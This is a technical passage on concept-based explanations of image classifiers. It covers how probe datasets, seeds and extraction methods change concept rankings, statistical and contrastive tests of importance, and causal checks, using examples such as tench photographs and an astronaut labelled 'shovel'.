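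Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. For each dataset, they predicted the network's answers from the concept labels and took the concepts with the largest coefficients as the explanation. For an ice hockey arena, the top concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, "dog" was a top concept with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

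NetDissect and TCAV were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. NetDissect labels individual neurons with the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels under the two datasets according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, even though each recognised its concept well in its own dataset.

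The low cosine may exaggerate the disagreement, because two different directions can pick out the same images if the activations fill only part of the space. The low cosine still matters for the sub-concept weights, because they depend on how each direction lines up with the class weights.

The datasets differ a lot in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. To measure the mismatch with the original training images, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to copy the original network's predictions. The retrained version matched the original's predictions for 75.7% of the ADE20k images and 63.7% of the Pascal images. They recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images.

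#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise a toilet. To test such assumptions, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a ResNet18's activations. They compared how well these classifiers detected the concepts with how well networks recognised the classes, using a score that adjusts for how common each concept or class is. The median score was 7.6% for the labelled concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species.

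They then took ten random scenes and the five most important concepts for each, according to a method called IBD. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they belonged to, including all five for both "bathroom" and "kitchen". Every scene had at least one such concept.

Some of the concepts had only about a dozen labelled examples, so a low score could reflect a lack of examples rather than the network's inability to detect the concept. But if a network can't reliably detect screen doors, a large weight for "screen door" in the bathroom class probably comes from something that appears alongside them.

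#### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online. Most saw photographs with a list of concepts, ticked the ones they could see, and used the resulting scores to predict which of four scenes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
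|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | Not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer concept lists took more time and made people miss more concepts, without improving their predictions. Even the shortest list had only a small advantage over example images compared with how widely individual scores varied. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

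#### Which findings apply to concepts found without labels

CRAFT and LENS don't use concept labels, but their results depend on the images, which determine both the directions and the totals behind the logit shares. A tench page built from an angling club's pictures would probably give the face more weight than one built from underwater photographs. LENS follows the advice about similar images, since it uses ImageNet pictures to explain a network trained on ImageNet.

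The finding about learnability doesn't apply directly to NMF, which takes its directions from the network's own activations, so there is no outside concept the network could have failed to learn. The problem returns when someone names a direction "torso", because the name implies that the direction detects torsos. A researcher can check whether it does with a few hundred photographs in which people have marked whether a torso is visible.

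The limit on the number of concepts probably applies here too, though the participants judged words rather than groups of crops. The ten sub-concepts on a LENS page are well within the range that people preferred, and CRAFT's 25 are near the top of it. However, a shorter list usually leaves a larger residual because it uses fewer directions.

### A procedure for checking a ranking

A researcher can find out how much a ranking depends on these choices by repeating the work:

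1. Draw a new random sample of the photographs, with replacement, and run the whole extraction again from a random start. Do this at least a hundred times if an interval is to mean much.
2. Match the sub-concepts of each run with those of a reference run.
3. Merge near-duplicates by adding up their contributions, using a rule fixed before looking at the ranking.
4. Report the range of each weight, such as the middle 95% of the runs, and how often each sub-concept came first.
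5. Repeat everything with other crop sizes, layers and numbers of sub-concepts, and report those results separately.

The sample should consist of whole photographs, because crops from one photograph are not independent. Recalculating only the weights would be quicker, but the intervals would then leave out the uncertainty in the directions.

#### Matching sub-concepts between runs

The Hungarian algorithm is the usual way to match directions between two runs. It pairs each direction in one run with exactly one in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses it to compare three sparse autoencoders. It reports the mean and median cosine similarity and the fraction of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

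One-to-one pairing works poorly if one run has a direction for the torso and the next has separate directions for the flank, belly and back, because two of those three must then pair with unrelated directions or stay unmatched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, let several directions match the same one. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations of GPT-2, a small language model, changing only the seed. For each direction in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. A researcher could use the same count for a tench page and report, for example, that "the torso reappeared in 94 of 100 runs".

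The threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for NMF. NMF directions have no negative numbers, so they all point into the same corner of the space, and even unrelated ones can have a high cosine similarity. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A researcher should first measure the similarities between clearly different sub-concepts, then set the threshold well above them.

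Requiring a second kind of agreement also helps. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds it both match. For NMF, the equivalent would be checking that the two sub-concepts have high coefficients in the same photographs.

#### An example with five runs

Suppose five runs on the invented tench class give these logit shares:

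| Run | Sub-concepts that match the torso | Head | Face | First before merging | First after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 13% | Torso | Torso |
| 2 | 57% | 29% | 14% | Torso | Torso |
| 3 | 62% | 25% | 13% | Torso | Torso |
| 4 | 21%, 20% and 18% | 28% | 13% | Head | Torso |
| 5 | 58% | 26% | 16% | Torso | Torso |

Without merging the torso's pieces, the largest piece's share ranges from 21% to 62%, and the head ranks first once. After merging, the torso always ranks first, with a share between 57% and 62%. The torso's total weight is therefore steady, but the extraction sometimes splits the torso into pieces, so both results are worth publishing.

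Merging sub-concepts that vary from run to run is reasonable if together they cover the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where directions that rarely reappeared individually still spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Removing these directions damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. If image classifiers behave the same way, a reader can trust the combined weight of an unstable group more than the order within it.

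### Statistical tests of importance

Intervals show how much a weight varies, but not whether a small weight differs from zero by more than chance. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed tests for this kind of question. They use concepts that the user names, and test three different hypotheses:

- **Global:** across many images, the network's output is independent of the concept.
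- **Global conditional:** the output is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known. For example, a stick may say nothing more about the answer "dog" once the tail and paws are known.
- **Local conditional:** in one particular image, adding the concept to a chosen set of known concepts doesn't change the distribution of the output.

Each test makes a series of bets against the hypothesis, starting with a wealth of 1. The global test takes two images and swaps their concept values. If the output is independent of the concept, the swapped pairs are statistically indistinguishable from the originals, and the bets win nothing on average. If it isn't, the wealth tends to grow. The test rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true.

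Testing many concepts makes a false discovery more likely, so Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold for rejection. With 20 concepts, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. They rank the concepts by how soon each test rejects, reasoning that a stronger dependence takes fewer images to detect. The error guarantee covers the rejections but not this ranking, because they leave open whether rejection times can be guaranteed.

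The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Teneggi and Sulam ran an experiment on images of digits, for which they knew the true relationships. With only 100 samples, the conditional test ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the top positions changed less with sample size than the lower ones. Agreement between the rankings for eight vision-language models was only about 0.5, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

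A concept can have a statistically significant result without contributing much to the output. Teneggi and Sulam prove that an output can depend statistically on a concept whose direction is perpendicular to the class weights. An angler's face could add nothing to the tench logit and still pass the global test because it tends to appear in the same photographs as a large torso. The conditional test reduces this problem but requires a model of how each concept varies with the others, which may be hard to build.

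CRAFT's sub-concepts could be tested this way by using their coefficients as the concept values. The tests would require photographs that were not used in the extraction. Their results would apply only to the one set of directions extracted, so the repeated extractions would still be needed.

### Methods that find more stable directions

Sparse autoencoders have made the problem more urgent, because their features can vary far more between seeds than NMF's do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that such features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

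Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. In one pair of runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the other run, where the closest direction had a cosine of 0.58. Their solution is to require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. In practice, they average 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction move slightly away from these averages. They compared the methods on DINOv2, using 2,000 concepts:

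| Method | Stability (average cosine between matched directions) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| RA-SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF that also work with negative activations. RA-SAE is as stable as these two methods and reconstructs the activations almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder.

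Some of its stability may come from directions that resemble each other. In the same comparison, the RA-SAE and NMF directions were concentrated in far fewer dimensions than the TopK directions, which makes a close match easier to find by chance. Fel and colleagues see this concentration as useful structure. Better evidence comes from a test with known answers. They made collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could identify each object. RA-SAE's average accuracy was about 94% to 96%, against 80% to 83% for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

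In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues traced part of the instability to how autoencoders compute coefficients. An ordinary autoencoder estimates all the coefficients in a single pass, and errors in these estimates affect how it adjusts its directions. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation, much as CRAFT does with non-negative least squares. It also penalises nearly identical directions that are active in the same example, which should reduce accidental splits like the three pieces of torso.

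Across four vision and language settings, the directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder, and the coefficients were 35.9% more consistent. The six did not include the archetypal sparse autoencoder, so the results don't show which of the two methods is more stable.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether directions that are consistent across seeds are more likely to be correct. They generated artificial activations from known directions and found a correlation of 0.90 between consistency and recovery of the true directions. For coefficients, the correlation was 0.99. This supports using repeated runs as a check when the true answer is unknown. But a method can also make the same mistake on every run. For example, it might always merge a fish with the hands holding it if the two never appear apart in the photographs.

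## What a weight says about a prediction

Even if a weight passes the faithfulness tests and barely changes between runs, readers will want to know what it means for the network's answers. In the Brown University interview, Serre took the 60% figure to mean that the system is more likely to classify an image with a tench torso as a fish than an image with a white man. His claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't follow from the 60%.

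### What follows from a 60% share

If the 60% is a logit share, the torso supplied 60% of the summed tench logit in the photographs that the network classified as tench, and everything else supplied 40%. If none of the other contributions were negative, the face supplied at most 40%, less than the torso. But if some were negative, the face could have supplied more than the torso, for example 70% if water supplied −30%.

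Serre's comparison covers different photographs: every picture with a torso and every picture with a man, including those that the network labels as something else. Suppose a researcher gives a network 100 photographs of a tench torso with nobody in the picture and 100 of a man without a fish:

| Photographs | Number labelled tench | Tench logit in each of these | Summed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
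| 100 torsos | 30 | 12, all from the torso | 360 |
| 100 men | 40 | 6, all from the face | 240 |

The torso supplies 360 of the 600 logits, or 60%. Yet the network labels 40% of the men as tench and only 30% of the torsos. If it labels the other 70 torsos as non-fish, such as fishing reels, and none of the other men as fish, Serre's statement is false for this network. A 60% share doesn't rule this out, because the label also depends on the other 999 logits, though a real classifier is unlikely to behave this way.

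A simpler reason to believe the statement is that a picture of a tench torso contains a fish, and most pictures of men don't. To test the statement, a researcher would count the fish labels the network gives to photographs of a fish with a person, a fish alone, a person alone and neither. They would first have to decide which labels to count as fish, because ImageNet has classes for tench, goldfish and several sharks but none for fish in general. It has no general class for men either, so the network has to label a man without a fish as something else, such as his suit.

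*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) covers part of this test. In 2019, Hohman and colleagues used a visualisation tool called Summit to argue that a network relies on the hands holding the fish to recognise tench, which would make it less accurate on tench without people. In the 2022 test, which used photographs from Google Images, the network recognised all 40 tench that people were holding and 39 of 40 in a net. The drop in accuracy came from tench under water. Groups of 40 are too small to reveal a difference of a few percentage points, but the network can clearly recognise tench without a person holding them.

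The remaining experiment is to show the network a man without a fish. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) provides a model for this, a collection of images for 100 ImageNet classes that show something that usually accompanies the object, but not the object itself. Four ImageNet networks still assigned some of these images to the class. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) explains that such a feature can cause two kinds of error. The network may predict "tench" when there is no tench, which an image of a man without a fish would test. The feature may also lead the network to choose the wrong one of two classes that share it, which an image of an angler with a carp would test.

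*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) and *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describe ways to alter a picture so that a network becomes more confident in a chosen class. When the chosen class was tench, human hands and faces appeared in some of the altered pictures. This suggests that hands and faces raise the tench score in those networks, but it doesn't show that a face alone is enough to make them predict tench.

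### How often and how strongly

A class weight also combines how often a sub-concept appears with how much it adds when it does:

average contribution = share of images with the sub-concept × average contribution in those images

Suppose a fishing net adds 8 logits but appears in only 5% of the tench images, while the torso adds 6 logits in every image. Averaged over all the tench images, the net contributes 0.4 logits and the torso 6. If nothing else contributes, the net has a logit share of 6% and the torso 94%. But in the images with a net, the net supplies 8 of the 14 logits, or 57%.

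The low weight is correct for the class as a whole but misleading for anyone whose photographs come from a fishing boat. If every picture contained a net, the net's share of the logit would be 57% without any change to the network. Publishing both factors next to the weight therefore helps. A sub-concept should count as appearing only above a threshold, such as a contribution of at least one logit, because NMF gives many sub-concepts small coefficients in images where nobody would notice them.

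In the Holistic paper, Fel and colleagues separate frequency from strength differently, with two measures:

- Prevalence is how often a sub-concept has the largest contribution of all in an image.
- Reliability is the network's accuracy on the images in which that sub-concept comes first.

For lemons, the texture of the peel has a prevalence of 90%. A pile of round, yellow objects has a reliability of only 40%, so the answer "lemon" is usually wrong when the pile is the main reason for it.

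Fel and colleagues describe prevalence and reliability as a decomposition of a sub-concept's global importance, but a logit share can't be calculated from them. In the two-photograph tench example, the torso comes first both times, so its prevalence is 100%, but its logit share is 60%. The head and face have a prevalence of zero and logit shares of 27% and 13%. Prevalence counts only first places, so a sub-concept that comes a close second in every image looks irrelevant.

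Multiplying each sub-concept's prevalence by its reliability and adding up the results gives the exact share of the network's "lemon" answers that are correct. If the pile came first in 5% of the images, its 60% error rate would account for 3 percentage points of wrong answers. This helps in deciding which errors to investigate. But the sub-concepts other than the peel share just 10% of the images, so their reliabilities are estimated from much less data. A low reliability also doesn't prove that the sub-concept caused the errors, because that sub-concept may come first in pictures that are difficult anyway.

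Reliability is closer to Serre's claim than a logit share is, because it concerns the network's answers. But it is measured on images that the network has already assigned to the class. If the face sub-concept had a reliability of 95%, the "tench" answers it dominates would nearly always be right, but the network could still label very few pictures of men as tench.

### The class score and the choice between classes

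The weights so far describe one logit, but the network chooses the class with the highest logit. In photograph B of the tench example, the torso adds 3 logits to tench, the head 2 and the angler's face 2. Suppose the same sub-concepts also add to the logit of a rival fish that anglers like to hold up:

| | Torso | Head | Angler's face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to tench | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
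| Contribution to the rival fish | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Difference | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of tench is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶), or 73%. Without the face, the logits are 5 and 3.5, and the probability rises to 82%. A list of weights would still make the face look like evidence for tench, because it supplies 29% of the tench logit in this photograph.

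Logit shares have a related weakness. Adding the same number to every class's logit can change the shares but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a second network is identical except that each unit of face adds 2 more to each of the 1,000 class logits. Both networks give the same probabilities for both photographs, but in the second network the tench logit in photograph B is 11 instead of 7. Over both photographs, the torso's logit share falls from 60% to 47% and the face's rises from 13% to 32%. Training usually penalises large class weights, which tends to keep such shared amounts small, but the definition of a logit share doesn't exclude them. They cancel out when one class's logit is subtracted from another's.

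On LENS, Serre Lab reports the cosine similarity between each sub-concept's direction and each class's weights, which gives a hint about rival classes. For example, a visitor could see that a face direction lies closer to the weights for another fish than to those for tench. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the class weight vectors, so it doesn't show which logit rises more.

### Contrastive Concept Importance

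Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, turn this difference into a weight. They choose a target class and a rival, which they call the foil, and divide the margin between the two logits among the sub-concepts. As in CRAFT, they find the sub-concepts with NMF. They then apply integrated gradients to the margin, with a baseline of zero. At the penultimate layer, this simplifies to

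uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**_target) − uᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **w**_foil)

In the example, the face gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. A positive result means the sub-concept favours the target, and a negative result means it favours the foil. Reporting both terms also distinguishes a sub-concept that has little effect on either class from one that raises both by nearly the same amount.

Visser and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet50 with ten sub-concepts per class. Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. One of the most important sub-concepts for "beagle" mattered much less for telling the breeds apart, because it raised both logits. Another clearly favoured the foxhound, although it came from the beagle images and the standard ranking did not show this. When they compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network less often confuses with the beagle,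 more of the beagle's sub-concepts favoured the beagle.

They also removed the top two sub-concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. Choosing them by the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the predicted direction more than choosing them by a random ranking did. The contrastive ranking also beat the standard one, mainly for sub-concepts that favour the foil. The standard ranking is fairly easy to beat on these if it is CRAFT's, as it is in the beagle example, because Sobol indices have no sign and can't identify such sub-concepts.

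Another test checked whether the top sub-concepts are specific to the pair. It removed them and compared the change in the beagle–foxhound margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. If removing two sub-concepts changes the first by 1 logit and the second by 3, the specificity is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Across 12 target classes, specificity tended to be higher when the foil was less similar to the target. For similar breeds, the top sub-concepts were partly evidence for "dog" in general.

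Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the weights more than their exact sizes, because NMF's reconstruction loses information. Their sub-concepts come only from the target's images, so a feature that appears only in foxhounds can't get its own weight. For tench, a researcher would need to choose several rival classes, since a sub-concept that separates tench from carp may not separate it from goldfish.

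### Malamutes, huskies and grass

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, build the contrast into the extraction instead. They train a simple classifier to separate the activations that support one class from those that support the other. They keep the activations on the first class's side, give more weight to those further from the boundary, and run NMF on these weighted activations.

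They applied this to the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, using a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Separate explanations of the two breeds looked almost the same, mostly dog faces. In the contrast, three of the four malamute concepts showed grass. To test whether the network uses the grass, they pasted various patches into 128 images that it had classified as huskies:

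| Patch | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Black | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Grass | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Crop of a tail | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Crop of a dog's head | 44.4% | 32.5% |

The black patch measures the effect of covering part of the picture. Compared with it, grass lowered the husky probability by 2.6 points and raised the malamute probability by 2.9. So the network associates grass with malamutes, but the effect is small, and husky stayed ahead on average. Readers might have expected a much larger effect from seeing three of the four contrastive concepts. The dog's head raised both probabilities sharply, as expected for a part that both breeds share.

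Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested whether concepts are enough to produce a classification. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took one crop for each of four concepts and stacked the crops into one image, using only crops that an ordinary ResNet50 did not assign to the class. The ResNet50 assigned the combined image to the class in 911 of the 1,000 cases. A similar test for tench could combine a torso with water or with an angler's face and show directly which combinations are classified as tench.

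### Which sub-concepts are enough

A sub-concept with a large positive contribution may not be necessary for the prediction. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of minimal concept sets. As long as they keep a sufficient set, the prediction stays the same whichever other concepts they erase. Erasing a contrastive set while keeping everything else changes the prediction.

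In photograph B, the torso forms both kinds of set by itself. It adds 1.2 logits to tench's lead over the rival, and the face can subtract only 0.5, so the classifier predicts tench as long as the torso is there. Without the torso, the head and face together put the rival ahead by 0.2. The face belongs to neither set, although it supplies 29% of the tench logit.

Checking every combination takes too long with hundreds of concepts, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the network's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They then need to test only the case in which all the other concepts are missing. They report evidence for this assumption in their experiments, but it fails in photograph B. The head alone gives tench a lead of 0.3, so the head would count as sufficient under this test, even though restoring the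 face makes the rival win.

Canizales and colleagues used the image-and-text model CLIP to define concepts from words, and tested several classifiers on everyday and satellite images. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient. The results also depended on how they erased a concept. For one ResNet18 and its correctly classified images of cars, the same search gave an average of 548 sufficient sets of concepts per image with one erasure method and 92 with another. They note that erasing one concept can also change how strongly others are present.

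### Removing a direction and removing the thing itself

These experiments erase concepts from the activation. If a researcher paints the face out of the photograph instead, every coefficient can change, and the tench logit changes by

Δy = Σ Δuⱼ(**v**ⱼ · **w**) + Δ**r** · **w**

where the sum covers all the sub-concepts and Δ**r** is the change in the residual. In photograph B, removing the face's coefficient costs 2 logits. Suppose painting out the whole angler also lowers the torso's coefficient from 1 to 0.8, because the torso direction responded partly to the fingers on the fish. With no other changes, the logit falls by 2.6.

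Even in activation space, researchers remove directions in different ways. Visser and colleagues set coefficients to zero, and they also try subtracting everything in the real activation that points along the chosen direction. In the earlier example, the torso direction was (2, 0, 1), the face direction was (0, 3, 1), and the activation (4, 3, 3) was two parts torso and one part face. Setting the torso's coefficient to zero leaves (0, 3, 1). Subtracting everything along the torso direction leaves (−0.4, 3, 0.8). The subtraction removes some of the face because the two directions overlap, and it gives a negative number that the layer would never produce.

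Adding a direction can have a much larger effect than removing one. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) includes an experiment on a photograph that a ResNet18 labels "driveway" with 69% confidence. Two separate removals left the label unchanged, but adding a different concept after each removal changed it to an apartment building in one case and a runway in the other. As in a deletion test, though, the altered activation may be one that no photograph produces.

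Editing the picture avoids this problem but requires choosing what to put in the gap. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares several ways of covering birds in photographs. An Inception-v3 classifier still named the right class for 26.4% of the images after blurring and 13.3% after greying out. Filling the gap with plausible background removed more of the evidence. A small effect after blurring may therefore mean that enough of the object is still recognisable.

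*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (2018) describes a tool for making such edits by hand. Painting out the masts in a picture of a dock changed the prediction to "ocean liner", but a network still recognised a baseball player after the ball, glove and base were removed. Both results would be hard to predict from a list of class weights, because other parts of a picture can make up for a missing one.

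### Correlated concepts and causal effects

When concepts usually appear together, it is also hard to tell which of them a direction represents. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of beards and neckties, which both appear mostly on men in photographs of celebrities. The directions learned from labelled examples of the two are very similar. The paper adjusts the directions to be closer to perpendicular, so that removing one concept affects the other less. *ICON decomposition* (2026) concludes more broadly that methods which examine one concept at a time can rate a concept as important even if the network never used it, because it accompanies one that the network did use.

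This problem affects NMF sub-concepts differently. A direction's contribution at the penultimate layer goes into the logit, so the direction can't merely correlate with the prediction. Only its name can be wrong, as with the earlier "traffic light" direction that may actually respond to cables.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of the thing in the picture as

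CaCE = E[ f(I) given do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) given do(C = 0) ]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The "do" means adding the concept to the image or removing it without changing anything else. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain an angler with images that don't, and these also differ in the size, position and lighting of the fish.

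To measure this effect exactly, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled the concept. In one, the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They also used celebrity photographs, with women and men as the classes and blonde hair as the concept. For these, they could only approximate the effect, by changing the hair colour with an image generator.

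| Concept | Frequency in each class | Causal effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (approximate) | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (approximate) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

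The plain difference is always larger than the causal effect. This is clearest in the top row, where changing the colour had no effect on the network, yet its output differed by 0.21 between images with red and green bars. The TCAV scores are shares of images, so although they are even further from the causal effects, a score of 0.76 doesn't mean an effect of 0.76.

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to produce images with or without a concept. For the red bars, pairs of newly generated images gave an estimated effect of 0.59, close to the true effect of 0.58, but edited versions of real test images gave only 0.30. In another setting, where red appeared in 99% of one class and 50% of the other, the edits gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. The generator is trained on the same correlated photographs as the classifier, so it may not change the concept properly,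 or it may change other things too.

They recommend two checks before trusting such estimates. Changing the class itself, such as turning a picture of a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect. Changing a made-up concept unrelated to the picture should have no effect, and in their test the effect was 0.003. A generator that fails these checks is not worth using, though passing them doesn't guarantee that it is right.

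### Editing the concept or everything that depends on it

Newer image generators make more realistic edits possible, so researchers have to decide what should change along with the concept. Removing only the face from a tench photograph leaves a headless body holding a fish. Removing the whole angler leaves the fish without support, so the edited image might show it lying on grass or swimming. Both are reasonable experiments, but they measure different effects.

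*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of concepts in face photographs, such as age, grey hair and glasses. To make a young person old, it generates several possible pictures and estimates from them the probability that the classifier would label the person "old". *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also changes the concepts that depend on an edited one, but demonstrates this only on a small set of artificial images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets a user switch concepts on and off during image generation while preserving the correlations between features. Preserving these correlations makes the pictures more natural but makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single concept.

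Researchers can use the same kind of edit to check the reasons a vision-language model gives for its answers to questions about pictures. In one example from *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a model's answer is that a photograph shows rugby, and the reason it gives is the oval ball. The test replaces the ball with a round one. If the answer stays "rugby", the ball was probably less crucial than the model's explanation indicated. Similarly, a researcher could check the name "torso" by changing only the torso in the picture and measuring whether the "torso" coefficient and the tench logit fall.

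### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a class weight supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The torso adds more to the tench logit than the face does, on average over the photographs labelled tench by the network | The average contribution of each | Yes, if the weight is a logit share and the face's share is known too |
| The torso is the largest contributor in most of these photographs | Its prevalence | No, but the contributions in each photograph do |
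| When the torso comes first, the answer "tench" is usually right | Its reliability, which requires correct labels | No |
| The torso favours tench over carp | Its contributions to both logits | No, a tench weight covers only one of them |
| The network would still answer "tench" without the face direction | All the logits after removing that direction | No |
| Seeing the angler's face makes the network more likely to answer "tench" | Photographs that differ only in the face | No |
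| The network is more likely to label a picture with a tench torso as a fish than a picture with a white man | The share of fish labels among pictures of each kind | No |

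## Using weights to find biases and explain errors

A class weight can't show why a network made a particular mistake, but the sub-concepts behind the mistake can suggest an explanation to test. The best-known diagnoses of this kind involve a network that labelled an astronaut a shovel, and networks that treated soccer players as evidence for a soccer ball, a cup handle as evidence for espresso and anglers as evidence for tench. Each diagnosis combines an observation about the network with a guess about the cause.

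"Bias" can also mean several things here. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues use more precise terms:

- A feature is *correlated* with a class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it, as bird feeders do with hummingbirds.
- It is *spurious* if the classifier has also learned to treat it as evidence for the class.
- It is *harmful* if it can produce the class label by itself, with no such object in the picture.

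If a sub-concept is named correctly, its positive contribution to the logit can show that a feature is spurious. To show that the feature is also harmful, a researcher needs pictures that contain it without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too.

### The astronaut and the shovel

In the opening example of the CRAFT paper, a ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues found the two "shovel" sub-concepts that most influenced this answer, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants", and mapped where each appeared in the picture.

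Only the influence of these two directions was measured. Fel and colleagues infer the rest of the explanation, which is that people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, so the network learned to associate the two and then mistook the spacesuit for ski pants. They write only that CRAFT "suggests" this, and that the network had probably never seen an astronaut's pants in training.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish why the classifier chose "shovel" over the other 999 classes. ImageNet has no astronaut class, so any answer would have been wrong. It does have a class for skis, and ski pants probably raise that logit as well. The dirt may have made the "shovel" logit higher, but only comparing the two logits could show that.

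The choice of sub-concepts also limits the possible explanations, because all the sub-concepts come from pictures that the network labels as shovels. They are unlikely to include a spacesuit, so "ski pants" may just be the closest match. A large residual for the astronaut photograph would suggest that the shovel sub-concepts describe it poorly.

The outline of a shape in the picture could also explain the mistake. In the Brown University interview, Serre said that a heatmap of the same picture highlighted a shovel-shaped area in the middle. If the outline caused the mistake, the network should still label the picture "shovel" after someone changes the texture of the pants and the ground, but not if the pants and dirt caused it.

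### Soccer players and cup handles

Serre also said in the interview that the main concept for a soccer ball is the presence of players on the field. He thought this was probably because most online pictures of soccer balls include players. He gave no weight for the players and no count of the pictures.

The ball could matter more than the players even though the players rank first. Its panels and outline could each rank below the players but together contribute more than they do, as with the torso split into three pieces. To find out whether the players are a harmful feature, a researcher would need to show the network players without a ball.

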